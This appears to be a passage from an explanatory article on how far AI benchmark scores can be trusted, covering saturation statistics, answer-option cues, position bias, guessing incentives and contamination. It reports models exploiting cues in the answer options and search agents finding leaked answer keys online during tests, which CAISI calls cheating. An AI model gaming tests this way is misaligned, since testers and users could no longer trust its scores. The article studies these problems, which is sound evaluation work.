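| GPQA Diamond, earlier scores | 87.7% and 82.9% | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| GPQA Diamond, September 2026 | 95.45% and 93.94% | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| MMLU, invented example | 91% and 89% | 0.77 | almost 0 |

(Akhtar and colleagues' appendix gives Diamond 564 questions instead of 198. With that number, the index in the first row would be 0.80 instead of 0.88, which is still high.)

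MMLU shows the problem most clearly. It has 14,042 questions, so a two-point gap amounts to about 280 of them. For scores near 90%, that gap is 5.6 times the standard error, too large to be plausibly due to chance. The index still rates MMLU's saturation as high, because it uses the square root of the number of questions and so treats the exam as if it had only 118.

Akhtar and colleagues made the adjustment because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the actual question counts, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and hardly ever count as saturated. But the ability to detect small differences is an advantage of a large test. A small difference on 100,000 questions may be real but of no practical interest, and readers cannot distinguish that case from a difference that may not be real if a single index combines the two.

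The cut-offs are also hard to relate to the definition of saturation. By the usual 95% standard, two scores are indistinguishable if R is below 1.96, but the index at that value is only 0.02. It reaches 0.7 only if R is below 0.6. This alone would make the index stricter than the definition, but the square root makes it more lenient. On a test as large as MMLU, the square root has a much larger effect, so a gap of more than six true standard errors can still count as high saturation.

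When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated their index using the full number of questions instead of its square root, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of five categories. Most moved to a neighbouring category. The index is therefore reasonably good for comparing the saturation of two benchmarks, but poor for counting how many benchmarks are saturated.

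### Comparing models question by question

The formula for SE_Δ does not account for both models having answered the same 198 questions. When testers publish each model's answers, a more precise comparison can use the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, since only those provide evidence about which is better.

Let b be the number of questions that only the first model answers correctly and c the number that only the second does. The standard error of the gap is then

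SE_paired = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

Suppose that the first and fifth models on Diamond disagree on seven questions, with five answered correctly only by the first model (b = 5) and two only by the fifth (c = 2). The paired standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.3 points. An analyst who had only the two totals and used the actual number of questions would get 2.3 points.

Even with pairing, Diamond is too small to distinguish the leading models. In the most favourable case for the leader, the first- and fifth-place models disagree on only three questions and the leader gets all three right. Two equally good models would produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time. Significance at the 95% level requires at least six disagreements, all in the same model's favour. That is a gap of three points, twice the present distance between first and fifth place.

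Akhtar and colleagues took their data from public leaderboards, which mostly publish only total scores. If the leaderboards also released each model's answers to individual questions, researchers could determine directly whether the top models differ, without using an adjusted n.

### What the saturated benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of them from the reports that major developers publish with their models. Saturation was high or very high in 29, and very high in 14 of those. The count of 29 is at the upper end of what reasonable choices would give, because using the full n would lower the index of every benchmark.

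They then looked for properties that predict saturation. Two stood out in a joint statistical model, the age of the benchmark and the number of questions:

- **Age.** The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. The trend fits the idea that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed target, but on its own it was not statistically significant.
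- **Size.** Larger tests had lower indices. Part of this result is built into the formula, since a larger n shrinks the standard error and so lowers the index for any given gap.

Several features that test designers rely on made no reliable difference to saturation. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. That is too few to justify listing private test sets among the myths about preventing saturation, as the Akhtar and colleagues slides for the ICML conference do. If two of the four were saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could lie anywhere between 7% and 93%. The study provides no evidence that keeping questions private prevents saturation, but it could easily have missed a real benefit.

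After the researchers adjusted for age, multilingual benchmarks no longer seemed to hold up better than English ones, which were 16 months older on average. Frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated, but not clearly so after the same adjustment. Tests written by experts did somewhat better than others of similar age. Experts wrote and checked every question in GPQA, but it still became saturated in about two years.

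The comparison of answer formats is better supported. The sample had 28 benchmarks with closed formats, such as multiple choice, and 31 with open-ended answers, and the two groups were of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between them. For example, models have to produce their own answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and the five best still scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, for a saturation index of 0.92.

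This counts against the claim that tests saturate because they are multiple choice. Guessing and recognizing the right option are reasons to doubt what a high score means, but they do not explain why scores bunch together at the top. Scores also bunch together on tests without answer options once models can do the tasks.

### When saturation means mastery

A saturated test is good news if models have learned to do the task. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is neutral in itself and a problem only when it doesn't reflect mastery. The index cannot show whether it does. Saturation requires scores near the ceiling, but the index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so every benchmark meets this requirement automatically.

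LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, has a saturation index of 0.99, although the best models score only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation, which a better generation of models could end. Faulty marking can also cause a plateau. They cite an OpenAI investigation of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. OpenAI examined tasks that models often failed and found that many had checks that rejected working solutions.

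A plateau may be permanent if the task has no single right answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) reuses the index to support this idea. It defines a reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the correct output that the prompt can resolve. The ceiling is 100% for a complete arithmetic problem but lower for a short story, where what counts as correct depends on tastes that the prompt doesn't specify. In the paper's comparison, the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores, whereas most writing benchmarks and some older sets of ambiguous questions levelled off well below that.

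The pattern fits his theory, but it may have a simpler cause, since scores on an old benchmark also level off if developers stop running it. Akhtar and colleagues warn that many leaderboards are out of date and omit recent models.

High scores on GPQA Diamond are better evidence of mastery than high scores on any of these tests. The top scores are within a few questions of any plausible ceiling, and specialists checked that the answers were defensible. Burnham interprets a high score to mean that a model will solve a self-contained graduate-level science problem, even one that only an expert in the field could solve. He adds that the test could not show how much this helps a working scientist.

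Adamczewski says that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would one day answer such questions, he would have predicted much bigger effects on the economy than those that had appeared by the time models reached 50%. Burnham replies that the investment and revenue AI has since attracted suggest the early scores did point to something important. They agree that models can now answer hard science questions but disagree about what follows from that.

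## What the answer options give away

On a multiple-choice exam, the model receives the correct answer along with the question and only has to pick it out from the wrong options. The chance level assumes that the options alone contain no clue to which one is right. Chandak and colleagues tested this assumption by giving models the options without the questions.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to choose the correct answer from the options alone. They used a benchmark's separate training questions if it had them. Otherwise, they split the test at random, trained the model on one half and tested it on the other. Accuracy above chance on the held-out questions means that correct and incorrect options differ in some regular way.

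| Benchmark | Chance level | Choices-only accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

SuperGPQA is a much larger, AI-assisted successor to GPQA. TruthfulQA v2 tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and GoldenSwag tests whether they can pick the most sensible continuation of a short text. The last column shows scores after the usual correction for guessing. On MMLU, for example, the model did as well as a candidate who knows 19% of the answers and guesses the rest.

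These figures measure how much information the options contain, not how much an ordinary model gets out of them. The trained model had practised on thousands of options from the same source. Without that practice, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro with the questions hidden, still more than twice the chance level. The trained model's figures are minimums, since a better classifier might find clues it missed.

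### How the right answer stands out

Take these invented options, with the question hidden:

> A) Yeast releases carbon dioxide, usually within an hour or two.
> B) Flour absorbs oxygen from the air.
> C) Flour absorbs nitrogen from the air.
> D) Flour absorbs hydrogen from the air.

Option A stands out because the other three are variations on one idea, which question writers tend to produce when they need three wrong answers quickly. A is also longer and more carefully worded, because the writer had to make it strictly true and had no reason to qualify the false options.

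Picking the odd one out worked so well on the original TruthfulQA that its makers replaced it with version 2, which has only one wrong option per question. Chandak and colleagues' model still scored 83% on the new version, so the right and wrong options must differ in other ways too.

Distractors written by a language model can add another clue. Suppose a model extends the bread question to ten options, and its six additions share a recognisable style. A classifier that has learned this style can discard all six and guess among the other four, which raises its expected score from 10% to 25%. If it does as well on those four as Chandak and colleagues' model did on MMLU, it scores 39%. That is close to the 41% on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra distractors. This calculation shows how ten options can give away more than four, but the two exams have different questions, and nobody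 has shown that the classifier worked this way.

Models without such training usually gain less from the options alone when the lists are longer. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) gave 27 models the options without the questions and corrected the scores for the number of options. Most models did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, though still better than chance. The two results are compatible if a model has to learn the style of the added distractors from examples.

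### Filtering works only against the model that did it

Deleting the questions that a model can answer from the options alone may not fix the problem. GoldenSwag consists of questions from an older test, HellaSwag, on which models did less well when prompted with only the options. Yet the trained classifier scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tried the same repair on 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for would-be appeal judges in Ukraine. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given only the answer options, in eight random orders per question, and averaged 38.3%. It was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, while guessing would be expected to do that on fewer than one. Ovcharov then removed every question that Haiku got right at least five times. On the remaining questions, about two-thirds of the exam, Haiku scored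 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

Stronger models could still answer many of the remaining questions from the options alone. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%, although most of the other models tested were close to 25%. The options on this exam are complete legal statements, so a model that knows the law can look for the one that states it correctly. In one question, the correct option says that a child under 14 may carry out "minor everyday transactions", which matches the wording of the Civil Code, while a distractor replaces "minor" with "various".

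The exam had been public since July 2024, so the models might have memorized it. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. But when given only the options, neither model did better on the questions it seemed to have memorized than on the others.

Better distractors did not solve the problem either. When Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices-only accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. A score that far below chance means the options still give away information, because a test-taker could avoid the ones that look right. A different format did work. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the four-option questions list several statements and offer answers such as "i and iii". Hiding the question also hides the statements, and GPT-5.6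 and Sonnet 4.6 then both scored 22.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### Do models use the clues when they can see the question?

A model that can guess an answer from the options alone may still read the question and work it out. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models do this, using 820 commonsense questions arranged in pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but opposite answers, so a model that ignores the question and picks the same option both times gets exactly one right.

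Any models that ranked high because of clues in the options should have fallen in the ranking on the paired questions, but none of the 12 models fell far. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.88 or 0.91 between the original and paired questions, depending on the prompt. With 12 models, a tau of 0.88 means that about four of the 66 pairs of models switched order.

This is good evidence that the clues didn't determine the ranking, but weaker evidence that they didn't inflate the scores, because clues that helped every model equally would raise all the scores and leave the order unchanged. The models were also early ones, such as Llama 2, that did not reason at length before answering.

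Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, compared newer models' answers with and without written reasoning. They tested 12 models on three benchmarks, which gave 36 combinations. Reasoning raised accuracy in at least 25 combinations when the models could see the question, but in only 15 when they saw only the answer options. Ovcharov found a similar contrast in Sonnet 4.6, where step-by-step reasoning clearly helped on full questions but made no statistically significant difference on the options alone.

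Balepur and colleagues also read 180 of the models' reasoning texts on ARC, a school science exam, to see how the models chose an answer without seeing the question. Some used superficial cues. One hidden question asked which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle.

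More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to reconstruct the question. On the bread item, a model might infer that the question was why dough rises and then answer it. When a model guessed at the hidden question and chose the right option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. A model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer, but these results suggest that choices-only accuracy partly reflects real knowledge. High choices-only accuracy alone does not show that a model is cheating or that a question is bad.

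The options can help even more when the model also has the question. It can try each value in an equation, or find that its result is not on the list. Chandak and colleagues observed that models typically solve the problem first, then start again or check the options one by one if their answer is missing. The list thus exposes mistakes that would go unnoticed in ordinary use.

Raman and colleagues measure this benefit by comparing accuracy with options (A_MC) and without them (A_free):

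E = A_MC − [A_free + (1 − A_free)/c].

The part in brackets is the score a model would get by answering the questions it can and guessing blindly at the rest. A model that scores 60% without options should score 70% with four options per question. If it scores 90%, E is the difference, 20 points.

Almost every model tested did better than this guessing baseline when it saw the options before reasoning. Among models with more than about 50 billion parameters, the raw gap between the two formats was 30 to 40 points. Part of that gap may come from grading, since a fixed program marked the free answers and could reject a correct one written in an unexpected form. The advantage mostly disappeared when non-reasoning models had to finish their reasoning before seeing the options.

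### Scores and rankings without the options

Chandak and colleagues removed the options from GPQA Diamond and marked the models' free answers by answer matching. They used only the 126 questions, out of 198, that two annotators considered specific enough to have a single correct answer without the options. Scores fell by more than 20 points, and the best of the models tested, all from mid-2025 or earlier, reached 60%.

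Losing the chance to guess explains only part of the drop. A model that can produce 60% of the answers would gain 10 points by guessing blindly among four options on the rest. The other 10 points or more must come from other help the options give, such as letting the model eliminate wrong answers, check its own answer against the list or recognize the right one. A model that scores 80% on the multiple-choice version may therefore produce far fewer of those answers without the options.

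The order of the models changed as well. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs fell considerably in rank. On GPQA Diamond, Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 fell, while small commercial models such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies tune these models for conversation, where users rarely supply a list of answers. A score of 60% on 126 questions has a standard error of 4.4 points, so small changes in rank mean little. Some changes were statistically significant, however.

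The questions that remain after filtering are not typical of the original exams. Chandak and colleagues say that filtering removed more than half of the questions overall. GPQA Diamond lost about a third. On MMLU-Pro, an automatic filter first cut about 12,000 questions to 5,500, and the annotators then accepted 493 of a sample of 800. Many questions in law, history and psychology dropped out because they make sense only with their options or have several good answers. The results therefore apply more to science and mathematics, where answers are often a single number or term.

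### Order and labels

A model can change its answer when the same options appear in a different order. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an earlier study by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka in which reordering the options produced accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75%, depending on the benchmark. They suspected that order matters when a model is uncertain among its top two or three choices.

Recent results fit that explanation. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answer options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Leading models' results changed on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions, and small models' results changed on 25% to 30%. In both groups, gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so total scores barely moved.

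A model's preference for certain answer positions becomes obvious when it has little other information. In Ovcharov's test with hidden questions, Sonnet 4.6 was right 12% of the time when the correct option came first and 65% of the time when it came last. GPT-5.6's accuracy varied by less than 9 points across positions. Replacing the letters A to D with digits or Cyrillic letters changed accuracy by less than 3 points in the three models tested, which suggests that position mattered more than the labels.

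A preference for one answer position can also be mistaken for knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% with the questions hidden, which looks better than chance, but it chose A 92% of the time, and A was correct on 29% of the questions. Ovcharov therefore subtracts the score that each model's preference for certain positions would produce alone. GPT-5.6 still scores 26.5 points above that baseline, while Llama scores half a point above it.

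Solved examples in the prompt can make a model favor an answer position it would not otherwise favor. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, made questions and options out of random words and assigned the "correct" answers at random. They moved the correct answer to the same position in all five examples and the test question. Some models scored above 95% by following the pattern.

Nowak and colleagues propose replacing the option letters with identical dashes and asking the model for the full text of the answer. Across 13 open models and five real benchmarks, this cut the variation in accuracy between option orders to about a third. On MMLU-Pro, however, it made no difference on average, and many models did best with the options in their published order. They attribute this to models relying on position, but a model that had memorised the published questions could show the same pattern.

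### Why guessing pays

Guessing raises a model's score on most benchmarks, because a blank or "I don't know" earns nothing, while a blind guess among c options earns 1/c of a point on average. A model that guesses blindly on 20 of GPQA Diamond's 198 four-option questions, instead of leaving them blank, will gain about five correct answers, or 2.5 percentage points. That is more than the 1.5 points between first and fifth place on Vals AI's final leaderboard.

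Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, abstaining is never the best strategy, however uncertain the model is. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that optimising models for such tests encourages the models to state guesses as facts.

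Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than t, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise abstain.

The table shows the effect on two imaginary models that take a 100-question exam with four options per question. Both can answer 80 questions correctly without guessing. The first leaves the remaining 20 blank, and the second picks answers to them at random and gets five right.

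| Penalty per wrong answer | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Score with blanks | Score with guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80 | 85 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 50% | 80 | 70 |
| 3 | 75% | 80 | 40 |
| 9 | 90% | 80 | −50 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

The traditional correction for guessing is a penalty of 1/3, but a candidate who can rule out even one option still gains on average by guessing. Larger penalties discourage these partly informed guesses too, which makes sense if a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer.

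Some human exams deduct points for wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Their instructions state the penalty, and Kalai and colleagues want the instructions given to models to do the same. If a tester tells models to choose an option and applies a penalty only afterwards, the tester cannot find out which models would have abstained.

The proof shows that current scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of the false information in models' everyday answers comes from that reward. Measuring this would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

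## Leaked questions and training for the test

A score also depends on what a model saw before the exam and what it can look up during it. If test questions or close copies of them turn up in either place, testers call this contamination. A model can also train on questions that merely resemble the test, which involves no leak at all. The flask question shows four different routes to a higher score:

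| Route | Example | What improves | How testers can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising leaked questions | The training data include the flask question and its answer | Recall of those questions | New or reworded questions |
| Training on paraphrases | The training data include a sealed tank that warms from 250 to 500 kelvin | Results on questions built the same way | Searching the training data by meaning, or comparing with a related test |
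| Practising the same kind of question | The model trains on thousands of other four-option science questions | Skill at the task and its format | Giving every model the same practice, or changing the format |
| Finding the answer online | A study website lists the flask question with its answer | Nothing, beyond showing that the model can search | Reading search logs, or blocking websites |

### Fresh copies of old tests

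The most direct check for memorised questions is to write new ones of equal difficulty and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for the school mathematics test GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. For each new problem, an annotator looked at three GSM8K problems and, without help from a language model, wrote one that needed about as many steps. Other annotators then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped it if their answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 passed all the checks and became GSM1k.

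A fall in scores suggests leakage only if the new test, GSM1k, is no harder than the old one. When 19 annotators tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close enough to the 20% expected from guessing that the difference could be chance. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, so GSM1k is, if anything, slightly easier.

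Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops (a rank correlation of 0.6), which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The scores of the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models of mid-2024 barely fell.

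Even the models whose scores fell could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size. The strongest models may have kept their scores because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could do school mathematics whether or not they had seen the test. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not fall, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

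MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU built to avoid leakage, isolates the effect of leakage less well because its makers also wanted a harder exam. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from more than 3,000 websites. They had GPT-4o rate the questions' difficulty and favoured fairly hard ones. Three language models checked the quality of the selection. The team then reworded the questions, shuffled the options and, half the time, replaced one option with "None of the other choices".

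GPT-4o's score dropped from 88.0% on MMLU to 73.4% on MMLU-CF. Zhao and colleagues also tested models on the new questions before and after each change, which shows where the points went:

| Version of the exam | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0% | 71.4% |
| New questions as collected | 79.8% | 65.3% |
| Reworded | 78.6% | 63.1% |
| Reworded and shuffled | 77.9% | 62.8% |
| Some options also replaced | 73.4% | 58.2% |

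GPT-4o's full fall of 14.6 points is not a measure of leakage. The first drop, of 8.2 points, could come from harder questions, errors in answer keys that no human expert checked, or leaked MMLU questions. Rewording and shuffling, which do not change what a candidate needs to know, lowered its score by only another 1.9 points. Replacing options lowered it by a further 4.5, but that change makes a question harder for anyone, since the candidate may have to reject every stated answer.

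Among models that scored above 80% on MMLU, Llama 3 70B's score fell least (13.1 points) and Qwen2 72B's fell most (18.6). Some very weak models' scores hardly fell, mainly because they were already low.

MMLU-CF has a built-in way to detect leaks. Half of its 20,000 questions are public and half are secret. Before publication, almost every model's scores on the two halves differed by at most a point. If a later model does clearly better on the public half, those questions have probably leaked into its training data.

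### Looking for memorised questions in newer models

The models in both of those studies are now old. Current models are hard to check because the leading developers do not publish their training data and reveal few or no token probabilities, so outsiders have to work from the models' answers.

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, developed a more general check for memorisation than looking for matches with a wrong answer key. A tester asks the model to predict a word in a document, first from the preceding text alone and then with similar documents placed in front of it. On unfamiliar text, the extra documents usually help. On memorised text, they tend to interfere. Each position j in the document gets the score

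δⱼ = (1 if correct with the extra documents, else 0) − (1 if correct without them, else 0).

A positive total suggests new text and a negative one suggests memorised text. Only about a tenth of positions change, so the method tests 16 positions per document that are likely to be informative. On 11 open models with known training data, it separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three earlier methods that also rely only on a model's output scored 0.56 to 0.73. But the unseen datasets were all newer than the seen ones, so the method may partly be detecting the age of the text. Lau and colleagues describe their results on closed commercial models as mainly exploratory.

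Small open models show clear signs of leakage. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Falcon3-3B-Instruct scored 78.1% on a check for memorised GSM8K text, while the older Pythia-1.4B scored 1.3%. Every model scored zero on a version of GSM8K that kept the wording but redefined the arithmetic operators.

The evidence for MMLU is weaker than it appears. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found substantial overlap, including the correct answer, for 13.8% of them. When they had GPT-4o paraphrase about 100 other questions, the average score of six models fell by 5.1 points.

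The individual results cast doubt on that average. GPT-4o gained 8.9 points on the paraphrases, and DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, got only 29% of the original questions right. A score so close to chance suggests that the software failed to read R1's answers properly. Reddy M and Karmakar also report that 72.5% of questions trigger "memorization signals", but a model could produce such a signal by filling in one missing word, which is often easy to guess from the rest of the sentence.

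*FrontierOR* (2026), a test of designing algorithms for large optimisation problems taken from research papers, checked whether more recent models already knew those papers. It gave each model only a paper's title and asked it to describe the problem and the algorithm. Claude Fable 5 showed signs of knowing 103 of the papers (57.2%), and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed signs of knowing about 30 each. *FrontierOR* then removed every task whose paper any model seemed to know. Claude Fable 5's results on three measures each changed by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, two down and one up. The leading models stayed in front, so knowing the papers did not explain the ranking.

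### Paraphrases that filters miss

Developers usually remove test questions from training data by searching for matching strings of text, which misses reworded questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such paraphrases in the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They searched a 1% sample of the data from the first stage of training and all the data from later stages. Software first found passages similar in meaning to a test question, and a language model then judged whether solving one would be enough to solve the other.

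They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test based on the programming contest site CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found word-for-word copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since fixed that error.

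To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about as much as on the half it had practised. Its score on a related test of detective stories did not change. They call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the model got better at MuSR questions in general but not at the wider skill they are meant to represent. The detective stories are weak evidence that the wider skill did not improve, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on them both before and after training.

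Results on other tests were mixed. Training on paraphrases of ZebraLogic puzzles did not raise the score on the unpractised half. Training on paraphrases of MBPP exercises raised the score on its unpractised half by 7 points. It also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55% to 67%, which suggests that the model was learning to program rather than just learning the test.

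A further experiment used a more realistic amount of practice, with four paraphrases of each practised MuSR question among 10,000 training examples. Three small models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unpractised half than copies trained without the paraphrases. Part of Olmo 3's advantage came from its comparison copy getting worse during training. The models also trained on the same small dataset ten times, so the effect in a large commercial training run could be quite different. Because gains that are partly shallow are still gains, Spiesberger and colleagues warn against treating their results as a debunking of AI capabilities.

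Their findings do show a limit of tests like GSM1k. If training on paraphrases helps with unseen questions in the same style, it will also help with a fresh copy of the test. A small drop on GSM1k shows that a model did not depend on remembering particular questions, but its skill may still be limited to one style of problem.

### Giving every model the same practice

A model can also improve on a test without seeing its questions in any form. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this in 56 base models. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding question-and-answer data to the first stage of training. Their formula for a model's accuracy A is

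A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r.

Here C is the computing power used in training, cₑ is the value of log C at which models start to beat chance, α is the rate of improvement after that, and r is the chance level. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' remaining lead was small and no longer statistically significant. Rankings also changed, by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K.

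Changing the question format gave further evidence that the newer models had mainly become better at multiple choice. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no lead over older ones when the software compared the probabilities of the full answers, but they had a large lead when the researchers listed the options with letters, as MMLU does. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when the researchers removed the letters. Memorised questions would be a poor explanation for this, because the questions were the same in both formats.

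Newer models may still have been better in absolute terms, because the comparison holds computing power constant and developers have kept increasing it. The comparison also covers only base models with at most 70 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier.

Whether such practice is cheating depends on what someone wants to learn from the score. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban this training, and it became a normal way to prepare. The researchers recommend giving all models equal practice before comparing them.

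The case against practice is that it can change what a test measures. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares two hypothetical models, one that has seen three GSM8K-style problems and one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second may be able to complete a familiar pattern. The second model's score would mislead someone who wants to know how it copes with unfamiliar problems, but it may be informative for someone who needs a lot of school mathematics done.

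The two halves of the 2024 experiment differ in the same way. Learning to pick a letter from a list has little use outside exams, so a lead on MMLU that comes from this skill is little evidence of greater knowledge. Working through 600,000 mathematics problems is closer to learning mathematics. A developer breaks no rule with either kind of practice, but it would be wrong to present the MMLU gain as new knowledge.

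Giving models equal practice is also hard. It takes extra computing power and enough suitable questions, and outsiders generally cannot freely retrain the leading closed models.

### Answers found during the test

Models usually take MMLU and GPQA without web access. Testers also give these exams to AI agents that can search the web, and the agents sometimes find the answer key. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) points out that this can happen even with a test written after the model's release, which cannot have leaked into its training data. CAISI used an AI tool to search its own agents' logs for such cases and had people confirm them. It found that successful cheating of any kind was relatively rare on most of its tests.

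In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity. When answering GPQA questions, the agents found copies of the test on Hugging Face, which hosts many public datasets, in 2% to 4% of attempts. The rate was about 3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test written by experts. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Those questions were only about 3% of the total, so even a 15-point drop on them would lower the overall score by about half a point.

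Overall GPQA scores hardly changed even when the agents could not search at all. The agents also scored no higher on the questions with leaked answers than on the others, and it was only when the site was blocked that the leak was found to have helped one of them. Comparing different questions can hide an effect if the leaked ones happen to be harder, so it is better to run the same questions with and without access to the site.

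Leaked answers are much more common on older medical tests. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch on six of them. It found the answer online for about 24% of questions in MedMCQA, a set drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, and for about 8% in the medical part of MMLU. When it found the answer, it nearly always answered correctly. Sometimes it first chose the wrong option because the website listed the options in a different order, then corrected itself.

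A model that finds a leaked answer might have answered correctly without it. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaked pages could explain about two points of its score. The largest inflation Wang and colleagues found was 4%, on medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent could answer far fewer without web search.

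### Checking the developers' own figures

Strong models did not do badly on GSM1k, whose questions they could not have seen, which suggests that their high scores are not mostly a product of leaked questions. Tests with private questions have also become saturated, although the sample of such tests is tiny. There is little public evidence on whether GPQA Diamond questions leaked into the newest models' training data, and the best-known reassurance addresses a different issue.

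Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA Diamond score with its own result. Six of the published scores were higher than Epoch AI's and two were lower, with an average difference across all eight of 0.7 points in the developers' favour. The largest gap in a developer's favour was for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which had a published score of 69.8% and scored 67.0% in Epoch AI's test. None of the differences was statistically significant.

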